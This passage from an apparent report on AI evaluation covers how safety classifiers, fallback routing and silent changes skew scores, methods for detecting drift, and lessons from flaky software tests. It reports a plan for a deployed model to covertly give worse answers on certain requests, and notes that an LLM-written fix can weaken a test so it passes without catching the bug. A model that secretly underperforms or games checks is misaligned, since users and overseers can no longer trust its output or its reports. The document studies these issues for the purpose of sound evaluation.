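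Safety scores can mix two models as well. Anthropic uses an automated audit in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios and a judge rates the behaviour. It used about 720 conversation-only scenarios to measure the effect of the safeguards. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks behaved slightly worse by Anthropic's standards than Mythos 5.1 alone. Anthropic attributes this to the fallback models answering some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

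Fallback therefore adds a term to the formula for a filtered system's violation rate, m(1 − c), where m is the model's own rate and c is the share of violations the classifier catches. The rate becomes

v = m(1 − c) + r·u,

where r is the share of prompts that the system reroutes and u is the fallback model's violation rate on those prompts. In the earlier example, with m = 10% and c = 95%, blocking gave 0.5%. If the system instead reroutes 12% of prompts and the fallback violates policy on 5% of them, the rate is 1.1%. Rerouting can be worse than having no classifier at all if the main model would have refused most of the flagged prompts and the fallback doesn't.

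In tests with hostile requests, the fallback model may answer nearly all of them. In one such test of Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, so the result is mainly evidence about Opus 4.8.

### Whether to test the bare model or the deployed system

Evaluators disagree about which of these systems to test. The argument for testing the deployed system is that it is the only one users interact with. Saxton argues that most failures occur in the router, the classifier and the other components around the model, and that buyers should judge them all together. The Batch's article similarly argues that evaluators should report both the model's best score and what a developer can count on in practice.

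There is also a practical argument for testing Fable, which was open to anyone with an account. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners, so independent evaluators couldn't repeat its published scores. However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable because Anthropic would have kept the private test questions for 30 days.

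Those who prefer to test the bare model can cite July as an example. The company can retune a classifier at any time, so a score for the deployed system may be out of date within weeks. A score for the bare model stays valid until its weights change. It also allows a fairer comparison of two models whose developers chose different levels of caution, and it shows whether a new round of training has helped.

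Risk assessment also requires testing the model without its safety layer. Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Evaluators would learn little about that danger from testing Fable, because its classifiers would block most of the relevant questions.

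Even without the safety layer, Mythos declines some requests because of its training, so its score doesn't measure capability alone. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions without that restraint. A tester who wants to measure pure capability would have to use one of those, which is even further from anything a customer can buy.

Whether to test the deployed system or the bare model, without its safety layer, depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer needs to know how the deployed system performs through the route they will use, while someone assessing what malicious people could do with the weights needs to test the bare model. A regression test should start with the deployed system, because testing the weights alone would have missed the July drop. But once a score has fallen, the developer needs the bare model's results on the same tasks to tell whether the model or the safety layer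 caused the drop.

Testers can avoid part of the dispute by recording which model answered each task and whether the answer passed. In the invented test, 70 passes out of 80 and eight out of 20 are enough to calculate all three scores. But testers can't tell from these counts how the main model would have done on the 20 rerouted tasks. To find out, someone has to run those tasks without the safeguards, and only Anthropic and its approved partners could do that with Fable 5.

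## Telling random variation from a change in the deployed system

Anthropic announced the new classifier that preceded the July drop in some of Fable 5's scores. A tester who missed the announcement would have had two different scores and could have explained the difference as either noise, the random variation between runs of an unchanged system, or drift, a change in the deployed system over time.

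Rerunning a test reduces noise but doesn't correct for drift. Suppose a system flagged six of 100 harmless questions in a single run in June, and an average of 9% of them across 20 runs in August. The August average has a standard error of at most 0.6 percentage points, but the standard error of the June figure could be as high as 2.4 points. More runs in August wouldn't reduce the June error, because they would only measure the August system. The three-point gap could be noise or drift, and the tester may never find out which unless someone kept more data from June.

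### One model name, several systems

Companies often sell numbered or dated versions of a model, and developers take the label to mean that the model will stay the same. At best, the label identifies a fixed set of weights. The company can still change the classifiers, thresholds and routing on its servers without changing the label. In its first two months, the name "Claude Fable 5" covered at least four arrangements.

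| Date in 2026 | Safety layer behind the name "Claude Fable 5" |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch, with hidden limits on help with frontier AI development |
| Mid-June | Requests of that kind go visibly to Opus 4.8 |
| 1 July | Return after the suspension, with a new cybersecurity classifier |
| Early August | About 85% fewer blocks on biology requests |

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported the July change. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) is the source of the August figure. If a biology test had lost 20 of its 100 questions to the old classifier, and its questions followed the general pattern, it would now lose three.

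One changed answer doesn't show that the system changed. A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch, and the classifier sent the question to Opus 4.8. By the time the newsletter published *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic was adjusting its biology classifier that week, so the classifier may have changed between the two attempts. But an unchanged classifier that flagged the question half the time would produce a flag followed by a normal answer in a quarter of all pairs of attempts.

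Systems can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

### How a retrained toxicity scorer changed published rankings

Perspective is a free service that scores how toxic a text is. Websites use it for moderation, and researchers have used it to judge language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to rescore texts it had scored in earlier work. Because the texts were the same, random sampling by a language model couldn't explain any difference in the scores.

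RealToxicityPrompts is a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that Perspective had scored by 2020. In February 2023, Perspective rated 11,676 of them toxic, down from 21,744. This is a 46% drop, although the paper reports 49%.

HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 models by the share of their output that Perspective rated toxic. It kept each model's original scores as it added new models, so its ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective. When the benchmark was only about six months old, rescoring changed the results for 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

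Drift also affected a comparison of methods for making models less toxic. The paper introducing one method, UDDIA, took its scores for older methods from an earlier paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the output together, UDDIA's main toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked more toxic relative to the older methods than it had in the original comparison.

Perspective's operators had warned that scores might change without notice. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' output and the date of scoring. They also recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, the maintainers should rescore every model.

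In 2022, before language models were in wide use, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found significant changes in a third of the machine-learning services they tested. There was less evidence at first that language models changed while keeping the same name. The same researchers' 2023 study of ChatGPT compared openly different versions, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), but later papers cite it as evidence of silent drift.

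Chauvin and colleagues looked for silent changes directly. They monitored 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider, for a combined 43 years. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Of the providers they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The changes remain suspected because the researchers couldn't check them against the providers' records.

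### The hidden safeguards of June 2026

Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5 listed three kinds of request that classifiers would send to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The 319-page system card described a fourth kind, "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train the largest models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in full.

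Anthropic would have Fable answer these requests less well, without telling the user, rather than refuse them or hand them to another model. The company named three possible methods: changing the prompt, applying steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity that push its behaviour in a chosen direction), and adding a small amount of extra training. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

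Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage". Late on 10 June, the day after launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguards visible and handle flagged requests the same way as those about cybersecurity and biology. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

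In a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the safeguards. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly with few false positives. Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests until it improved the classifiers.

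This reasoning is plausible, since it is harder to tell whether a rewording worked from a slightly worse answer than from a clear refusal. But the LessWrong post asks why Anthropic didn't also hide its safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if hiding a safeguard makes it more robust.

The critics' best argument was that users can't report a false positive they can't see, so the company would lose the complaints that have helped it improve its classifiers. The safeguard could also widen without anyone outside the company noticing. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, AI safety researchers couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard. thezvi adds that far more people would worry about sabotage than would experience it, and argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would do less harm.

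Others objected to the restriction itself, and making the safeguard visible doesn't answer that objection. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

A benchmark about training large models could consist mostly of affected requests, even though the estimated rate of 0.03% is too low to change an average over ordinary requests. The benchmark's score would then understate what the model can do. The usual ways of handling rerouted tasks wouldn't help, because they all require the tester to know which tasks were rerouted.

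In the same post, thezvi points out that every AI company limits some answers in ways users can't see, for instance through training. But a limit that comes from training stays the same as long as the weights do, while a company can change a limit applied on its servers at any time.

A fallback model's answer can be hard to distinguish from the main model's. After the reversal, one commenter on the LessWrong post described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

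### How an outsider can detect a change

A tester can send the system a small, fixed set of prompts, called canaries, at regular intervals. Since answers vary anyway, the tester needs a two-sample test, which estimates how likely it is that two sets of answers would differ this much if the system hadn't changed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for text. For each prompt, it compares answers in pairs and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If A is the average count within the old sample, B the average within the new one and C the average between the two, the difference between the samples is

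D = A + B − 2C.

If the system hasn't changed, old and new answers should resemble each other as much as they resemble answers from their own sample, so D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. If 1% of shuffles give a value at least as large as the original D, the p-value is 1%.

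With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, where power is the probability of detecting a given change. The researchers' changes were watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text, and storing the weights with fewer digits. In 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whereas a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only one or two such results by chance.

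Later tests are cheap enough to run every hour. In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the model's leading candidates for the next token. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The 2026 paper's method, B3IT, needs only the model's answer. It looks for prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the model then tends to make it return the same one every time.

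The table gives the authors' own figures. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Queries | Performance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | About 250 answers of up to 50 tokens | 77.4% median power | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | One token an hour, with log-probabilities | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year |
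| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 (B3IT) | 15 one-token answers an hour | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year |

The AUC figures come from different sets of small, artificial changes. On the 2025 set, Gao and colleagues' test had an AUC of only 0.670, so it is better suited to larger changes. B3IT works best at a temperature near zero, which some recent models don't allow. In a trial on 53 endpoints over 23 days, B3IT found eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model went to a larger one.

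When a model's weights are downloadable, a tester can compare a company's service with a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) does this by checking how highly the trusted copy ranks the service's answers. With the same number of queries, this test outperformed Gao and colleagues' method, even when only some answers came from a substitute model. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test typically needs 100 answers from the trusted copy for each answer it checks. Outsiders can't use it on Fable 5 because they don't have the weights.

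### Canary prompts for a safety layer

These tests can miss a change in a safety layer. Retraining a model usually affects its answers to all kinds of prompts. For example, Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and could detect the change from its continuations of Wikipedia articles. But changing a classifier's threshold affects only the prompts that score near it.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, give a formula that shows the problem. They study relays, services that resell access to other companies' models and may secretly substitute a cheaper one for some requests. The distribution of answers to a prompt x is then

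P(y | x) = [1 − π(x)]·P_main(y | x) + π(x)·P_other(y | x),

where π(x) is the probability that the request goes to the other model. Fallback to another model fits the same formula. Miao and colleagues' test asks the model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because different models have different favourites. It needs 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. But a safety classifier would almost never flag a request to pick a colour, so π(x) would be close to zero. The test would probably find nothing wrong with a system that sent every question about biology elsewhere.

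Sending a random sample of ordinary requests wouldn't help much either. A change that affects a share π of requests shifts the average result by only π times as much as a change that affects all of them, so the number of requests needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/π². When π is 0.03%, a tester needs about 11 million times as many requests. To detect the hidden safeguards, a tester would have needed prompts about training large models and, for comparison, answers from the same model without the safeguards. The public couldn't get those answers.

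To monitor a safety classifier, a tester should choose canary prompts that the classifier flags only some of the time. For example, the tester could send the same borderline but harmless security question 20 times a day, each time in a new conversation.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in 20 requests | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

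On day 6 the flags rise from two to eight. If the tester compares only days 5 and 6 and shuffles the 40 results, a gap at least this large appears 6.5% of the time, so chance is still a reasonable explanation. Comparing day 6 with all five earlier days, which had ten flags in 100 requests, gives much stronger evidence of a change, because shuffling those results puts eight or more flags on day 6 only about 0.2% of the time. Both calculations assume that requests on the same day are independent, so spreading them over the day is better than sending them all at once.

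By day 10, the tester can also use change-point detection to estimate when the change happened. A simple version tries every possible dividing line between days and compares the average before it with the average after. The difference is largest when the line falls between days 5 and 6, where the average rises from 2.0 flags to 8.4.

A tester who checks every day needs a strict threshold, because at the usual 5% significance level an unchanged system would set off about 18 false alarms a year. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues compared each endpoint's latest 24 hourly results with the previous 24. They reported a change only if the difference between the two sets was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average difference. This avoids many false alarms but could miss a gradual change, because each set of results would differ only slightly from the one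 before. Comparing every new result with a fixed baseline would catch such a change.

None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or settings could trigger their test even when the model was the same. Adding a second set of canaries, on subjects no classifier would flag, would narrow the possibilities. If only the responses to the borderline canaries change, the safety layer is the most likely cause, although a classifier that reads answers could also be reacting to a change in what the model writes.

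### What to record for each run

Testers can compare a result with later ones only if they know which system produced it. The model's name isn't enough to identify the system, so they need to record the following at the time of the run.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date and time of each request | Shows whether the run came before or after a known change |
| Surface (app, API or other interface) and type of account | Fallback and access can differ between them |
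| Exact model version and settings | Identifies the main model as closely as an outsider can |
| Safeguard settings | Shows any exemptions, whether fallback was on, and to which model |
| Fallback events for each task | Shows which model produced the answer |
| Refusal category for each task | Shows, in most cases, which classifier intervened |
| Judge version, instructions and grading date | The judge can drift too, as Perspective did |
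| Raw transcripts, including blank and unfinished answers | Lets others grade the answers again |

Testers should also save the company's documentation. Anthropic edited the Fable 5 system card on 11 June to describe the visible safeguards. It noted the edit in a changelog, but the current text no longer includes the original description of the hidden safeguards.

The company won't disclose its classifiers' thresholds, but canary results from the same day can partly make up for that. Before trying to explain a difference in scores, a later team can send the same canaries. If the flag rate is very different, the team will know that the system has changed.

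Raw transcripts are the most useful item on the list because others can grade the old answers with a new judge, as Pozzobon and colleagues did with Perspective. Testers can't collect more answers from a system that no longer exists, so those who expect to compare versions later should collect more than the first score requires.

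## What software engineers have learned about flaky tests

A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code. Software engineers dealt with such tests long before anyone evaluated language models. Because conventional programs are mostly deterministic, engineers can often trace a changed result to a particular line, which outsiders can't do with a hosted model and its classifiers. Studies of flaky tests therefore give fairly clear evidence about where variation comes from and how people react to it.

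### Flaky tests, broken tests and intermittent bugs

A software test runs a piece of code and checks the result with an assertion, a statement that must be true for the test to pass. Suppose a shop's program should charge £30 for an order. If someone typed £31 in the test, the test is broken and fails on every run until it is corrected. If the test sometimes reads the total before the program has finished adding it up, the test is flaky. If the program itself charges twice whenever two customers pay at the same moment, the program has an intermittent bug.

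In practice, the last two are hard to tell apart. Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, give a formal definition. Someone runs a test n times under the same conditions on the same code, recording rᵢ = 1 for a pass and rᵢ = 0 for a failure. The test is flaky if

0 < Σ rᵢ < n.

This definition uses only the results, so it doesn't locate the fault. A correct test that catches the double charge in one run out of ten counts as flaky, even though the bug is real.

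Whether a test counts as flaky also depends on the number of runs, n. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 26% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time. Any published share of flaky tests therefore depends partly on how many times someone ran them.

### Where the variation comes from

*An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014) was the first extensive study of what causes flaky tests. Luo, Hariri and colleagues searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts over 150 open-source projects, for messages containing "intermit" or "flak". Of the 1,129 changes they found, 486 probably fixed a distinct flaky test. They examined 201 of these in detail and identified the cause in 161.

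The table gives the number of fixes for six of the causes. The first three examples simplify code from the Apache projects HBase, Hive and Hadoop, and the others are invented. The command `sleep(2)` pauses the test for two seconds.

| Cause | Fixes | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting on asynchronous work | 74 | `start(server); sleep(2); assert server.online` | The server takes more than two seconds to start |
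| Concurrency | 32 | `for key in settings: copy(key)` | Another part of the program changes `settings` during the loop |
| Test order | 19 | `test_read` opens a file that `test_write` creates | `test_read` runs first |
| Network | 10 | `assert fetch(address).ok` | The connection drops |
| Time | 5 | `day = today(); run(job); assert job.date == day` | Midnight passes while the job runs |
| Randomness | 4 | `n = random_byte(); assert 100 / n > 0` | n is 0, once in 256 runs on average |

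Most of the remaining fixes dealt with resources that a program had failed to release, such as memory or database connections. Tests that measure speed can also be flaky. Parry and colleagues (2021) show a test from PySyft, a machine-learning library, that checks how long an operation takes. A busy machine could make such a test fail even if the code is correct.

Some fixes remove the cause, while others only make failures rarer. In the HBase case, developers replaced the two-second pause with an instruction to wait up to 180 seconds for the server to respond. Luo and colleagues judged that 23 of the 42 fixes of this type removed the flakiness completely. None of the 20 fixes that added or changed a fixed pause did, because a slow enough machine can take longer than any fixed pause.

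Flaky tests are usually flaky from the day someone writes them. This was true of 126 of the 161 tests (78%). Where the history was clear, developers took an average of 388 days to fix them.

In 38 of the 161 cases (24%), the developers also changed the code under test, and 94% of those changes fixed a bug. More than one in five of these flaky tests had therefore revealed a real bug. The share among all flaky tests could be lower, because the study included only tests that developers had repaired, and they may be more willing to repair a test that has exposed a bug.

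### How common flaky tests are

The best-known figures come from Google, where Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests had some flakiness. About 84% of the changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test.

An earlier figure from Google is much lower because it counts all test failures, not just changes from pass to fail. Micco had told Luo and colleagues that flaky tests caused 73,000 of the company's 1.6 million daily test failures, or 4.6%. A broken test changes from pass to fail once, then fails on every run until someone fixes it. A flaky test soon passes again, so it can produce a new change from pass to fail every few days. Flaky tests can therefore cause most of the new failures, which engineers have to investigate, but only a small share of all failures.

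Flakiness also varies with the kind of test. A later post from Google gives a much lower overall share of flaky tests, 1.65%. The share was 10% to 19% for tests that operate a web browser through a tool called WebDriver, and 25% for tests that use a simulated Android phone. According to the post, the tools may not be the cause, since the size of a test predicted flakiness better than the choice of tool did.

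Replying to readers on Google's testing blog in 2016, Micco said the company kept no accurate count of how many flaky tests were hiding faults in its products. He added that a test that fails reliably is far better than a flaky one, because it gives a clear signal about what to do. One reader argued that complex tests that never flake also tend never to find bugs, because the conditions that make a test unstable are the ones that produced the bug. The reader's view is one engineer's opinion, but it fits the real faults that Luo and colleagues found.

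At Facebook, engineers stopped trying to sort tests into flaky and reliable ones. Harman and O'Hearn, who described the company's problems with flaky tests in 2018, suggested that researchers should assume all tests are flaky, according to Dutta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*. The company, now called Meta, has used a measure built on this assumption since mid-2018. Facebook's *Probabilistic Flakiness* (2020) defines a test's score as

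P(the test fails | it could have passed on the same code and in the same state of the world),

where the state of the world means things like configuration and outside services.

The score comes from a model in which each test has two unknown numbers. One is p_b, the chance that the code or the state of the world is bad, so that the test fails however often it runs. The other is p_f, the chance that it fails when nothing is wrong, which is the flakiness score. If engineers retry each failure once, there are three possible results:

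- It passes the first time, with probability (1 − p_b)(1 − p_f).
- It fails and then passes, with probability (1 − p_b)·p_f·(1 − p_f).
- It fails twice, with probability p_b + (1 − p_b)·p_f².

Dividing the second probability by the first leaves p_f. If a test passes the first time on 882 occasions and fails and then passes on 88, its score is about 10%. Facebook's software uses the whole record and gives a range of plausible scores, which narrows as results accumulate. If a configuration error breaks a deterministic test for a week, the test will fail many times but still score close to zero, because it never fails and then passes.

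The score doesn't distinguish an unreliable test from an unreliable product. If the shop's double charge occurs in 10% of runs, a correct test for it gets the same 10% score as a badly written test that fails equally often. Facebook's engineers adopted this rule because developers already trust a pass and treat a failure as a hint to run the test again. The company admits it has no good theoretical explanation for this habit. The rule makes sense when a single pass shows that the code works, but much less sense when the code can behave differently each time.

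Facebook also found that rewriting a test can lower its score only to a certain limit. Going lower requires changing the framework, the software that runs the tests. Facebook compares each test's score with this limit, which is the score of the simplest possible test in the same framework. The limit was well below 1% for unit tests, which check one small piece of code, but reached 10% in some frameworks for end-to-end tests, which exercise a whole product.

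### What false failures do to trust

False failures add up over many tests in the same way as false alarms over an agent's steps. If 100 independent tests each fail falsely 1.5% of the time, the chance that at least one does so in a given run is

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ = 78%.

Concentrating the flakiness in fewer tests makes little difference to the chance that at least one test fails falsely. If 16 of the 100 tests are flaky, as in Google's figures, and each of them fails falsely 9.4% of the time, the average false failure rate across all 100 is still 1.5%, and the chance of at least one false failure in a run is 79%.

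Micco put the average Google project at about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release. At a false-failure rate of 1.5% per test, about 15 tests would fail falsely in each run, and only about one run in 3.7 million would have no false failures. To limit false failures to 5% of runs, each test could fail falsely only about once in 20,000 runs. These calculations assume that tests fail independently. Tests that share a slow server may fail together, which would leave more runs free of false failures.

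Suppose that 5% of code changes break something and that the 100 tests always detect it. Since 78% of the harmless changes also produce a failure, only about 6% of failing runs contain a real fault. A developer would investigate about 15 false alarms for each real fault. If each test failed falsely only once in 2,000 runs, about half of the failing runs would contain a real fault.

Developers who assume that a test failure is probably false are usually right, which makes the habit hard to break. Micco reports that they commonly ignore legitimate failures in flaky tests, and that some later realised their code had caused a failure they had dismissed. He compares them to airline pilots who ignored an alarm on 737s because it had so often been wrong. At Facebook, engineers quickly learned to ignore a flaky test and eventually removed it, which left that part of the product untested.

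Waiting for further runs to see whether a failure is real adds to the damage, because colleagues keep submitting changes in the meantime and the list of possible causes grows. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), practitioners asked for tools that monitor the state of the system, partly to help them debug flaky tests.

### Software that is random by design

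Randomness caused very few of the flaky tests in the Apache projects. Dutta and colleagues studied software in which randomness is essential, so their work is the closest precedent for AI evaluations. They started with 345 projects that depend on PyTorch, which is used to train neural networks, or on Pyro, PyMC3 or TensorFlow Probability, which fit statistical models, often by random sampling. Using a keyword search and manual checks, they found 75 bug reports and code changes that dealt with flaky tests, in 20 of the projects.

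The algorithm's own randomness caused 45 of the 75 cases. Training accounted for 37 of these, random input data for five and sampling from a model for three. Errors in handling floating-point numbers caused another five cases.

One test in a toolkit called garage trains a program to play a simple game and then asserts that its average score is above 20. The algorithm requires the program to pick some moves at random during training, so the final score varies and is occasionally below 20. The code has no bug, and the only thing to fix is the assertion.

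The developers' fixes reflect this. The table separates the cases where the algorithm was random from the rest. It includes 79 fixes because four cases had two fixes each.

| Fix | Random algorithm | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Change the assertion's threshold | 14 | 1 |
| Fix the random seed | 11 | 1 |
| Mark the test as flaky, so that it reruns after a failure | 9 | 1 |
| Change the test's settings, such as the length of training | 8 | 0 |
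| Remove or disable the test | 5 | 5 |
| Correct the test's code | 2 | 11 |
| Correct the code under test | 0 | 9 |
| Other | 0 | 2 |

None of the 49 fixes for random algorithms corrected the code under test, whereas nine of the other 30 did. The algorithms may have had no bugs, but a developer who expects results to vary also has less reason to look for one, and a looser threshold could hide a small fault indefinitely. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it counted only the changes developers made, not the bugs they missed.

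Developers often chose tolerances by reacting to failures. A test in cleverhans, a library for studying attacks on image classifiers, asserted that a model's accuracy on manipulated images was below 0.06. The accuracy occasionally exceeded that limit, so the developers raised it to 0.07. The test would then have failed less often, but the change didn't establish how much less often, or how bad a fault had to be for the test to catch it. Dutta and colleagues say developers choose such limits using heuristics, which can make a test too strict or too lenient.

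Fixing the seed avoids the need for a tolerance. One PySyft test trained a small network and checked that its error had fallen by the end, but the error didn't always fall. The developers set the seed to 42, shortened the training and asserted that the final error was exactly 0.18085284531116486. The test became deterministic, but it now covers only one of many possible training runs. It could also fail after a harmless change that alters the order of the random draws.

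A fixed seed can hide a problem too. When the researchers removed the seeds from geomstats, a geometry library, a test began to fail under TensorFlow but not under the other two numerical libraries it supports. The test allowed an error of only 10⁻⁶, which was too strict for the less precise number format that TensorFlow uses by default. Because of this lower precision, the developers accepted a tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

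The developers of another project, PsyNeuLink, rejected a wider tolerance. Their test compared a result with the exact value that one seed had produced, and they had already updated that value several times because the sequence of random numbers had changed. They wanted the test to fail in such cases so they could examine every failure and decide whether their code was at fault. This policy is reasonable for a team that sees such failures a few times a year, but it would be unworkable with 15 false failures in every run.

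Dutta and colleagues built a tool called FLASH to find flaky tests before they cause trouble. It runs each test at least 30 times with different seeds and continues until the distribution of results settles, up to 500 runs. Of 3,166 assertions in the projects, 32 failed at least once. Eleven of these failures revealed flaky tests that the researchers hadn't known about, and developers confirmed ten. But about 90% of the assertions that ran gave the same value in all of the first runs. The researchers suspect that many of these tests set their own seeds, which FLASH doesn't override, so FLASH may have missed some flaky tests.

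### Tests that language models write and repair

Developers now use language models to write many of their tests. These tests are ordinary code, so the model's randomness doesn't affect them once they are written, but the model can write flaky tests, just as a person can.

Berndt and colleagues asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, to extend more than 5,000 test files for four database systems. They ran the existing and new tests 30 times each. For SAP HANA, a commercial database, 0.07% of the existing tests were flaky, compared with about 0.3% of GPT-4o's passing tests. For MySQL, GPT-4o's tests were flaky less often than the existing ones. SQLite and DuckDB had no flaky tests until the models added nearly 100. These numbers are small, and GPT-4o's figure for SAP HANA comes from five flaky tests, so the results don't establish that models write worse tests than people do.

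Of the 115 flaky tests the models wrote, 72 (63%) were flaky because they assumed that a database would return rows in a particular order when nothing guaranteed it. The models also copied flakiness from the examples they saw. When the researchers added an assertion that failed at random half the time to the existing tests, the models reproduced it in two thirds of the new SAP HANA tests and half of the new MySQL tests. A team that already has many flaky tests could therefore end up with more of them by asking a model to write new tests.

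*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison, covering 179,732 test files written by AI agents and 24,941 written by people. The agents' files contained an average of 0.41 patterns associated with flakiness, such as fixed pauses, network calls and random numbers, compared with 0.30 in the human files. These averages measure risk, not observed failures, because a test can open a file or call a network safely. They are also per file, so the agents would score worse if they simply wrote longer files.

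Language models can also repair flaky tests. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Uber used on 1,115 flaky tests over six months. The system runs a test up to 1,000 times to reproduce the failure, gives a language model the parts of the program that seem relevant, and repeats the runs to check the proposed fix.

| Stage | Tests | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
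| Flaky tests attempted | 1,115 | |
| Failure reproduced | 798 | 71.6% |
| Fix produced | 380 | 47.6% |
| Fix accepted by developers | 197 | 51.8% |

The system repaired 18% of the tests it attempted. Seven in ten of the accepted fixes dealt with the timing of concurrent work or with unordered collections, and both problems have well-known solutions.

Developers rejected some fixes that were hard to read or didn't use the team's own testing tools. A more serious objection was that an easy fix can weaken the test. In one case, a test sometimes failed because it finished before a background task had made an expected call. A proper fix makes the test wait for that task. An easier one lets the test pass whether or not the call happens. Both would stop the false failures and pass all 1,000 check runs, but the easier fix leaves the test unable to detect a missing call.

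Uber's system can edit tests but not the product. If the pattern in the Apache projects holds at Uber, more than a fifth of flaky tests point to a bug in the product, and the system can stop those failures only by changing the tests that exposed the bugs.

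## Which remedies for flaky tests carry over to AI behaviour

Engineers who rerun a flaky test until it passes, or stop letting it block releases, assume that its failures are unrelated to the product's quality. They are often right. If a test fails because its container (the isolated environment it runs in) crashed, the program customers use is no worse. But if an AI system gives a forbidden answer in one in ten conversations, a good answer on the second attempt doesn't help the user who got the bad one.

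*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a framework for testing AI agents, argues that software engineers treat flakiness as a defect to eliminate, whereas nondeterminism in an agent is a feature that tests must accommodate. This is true of the agent's own choices but not of the harness, which is ordinary software and can crash or time out. Testers therefore have to know whether a failure came from the agent or the harness before they choose a remedy.

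### Sorting failures into harness, safety layer and model

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that a developer may be unable to tell whether an agent failed because of a real defect, chance in sampling, a fault in the environment or a mixture of these. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into a shell of conventional code, a layer that assembles prompts, and an inference core that contains both the model and the safety mechanisms. For sorting failures by cause, it is better to separate the model from the safety mechanisms, because a company can change a safety classifier without changing the model.

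A tester who has kept the raw records can sort most failures by working down this table.

| What the tester finds | Source | What to do in a safety test |
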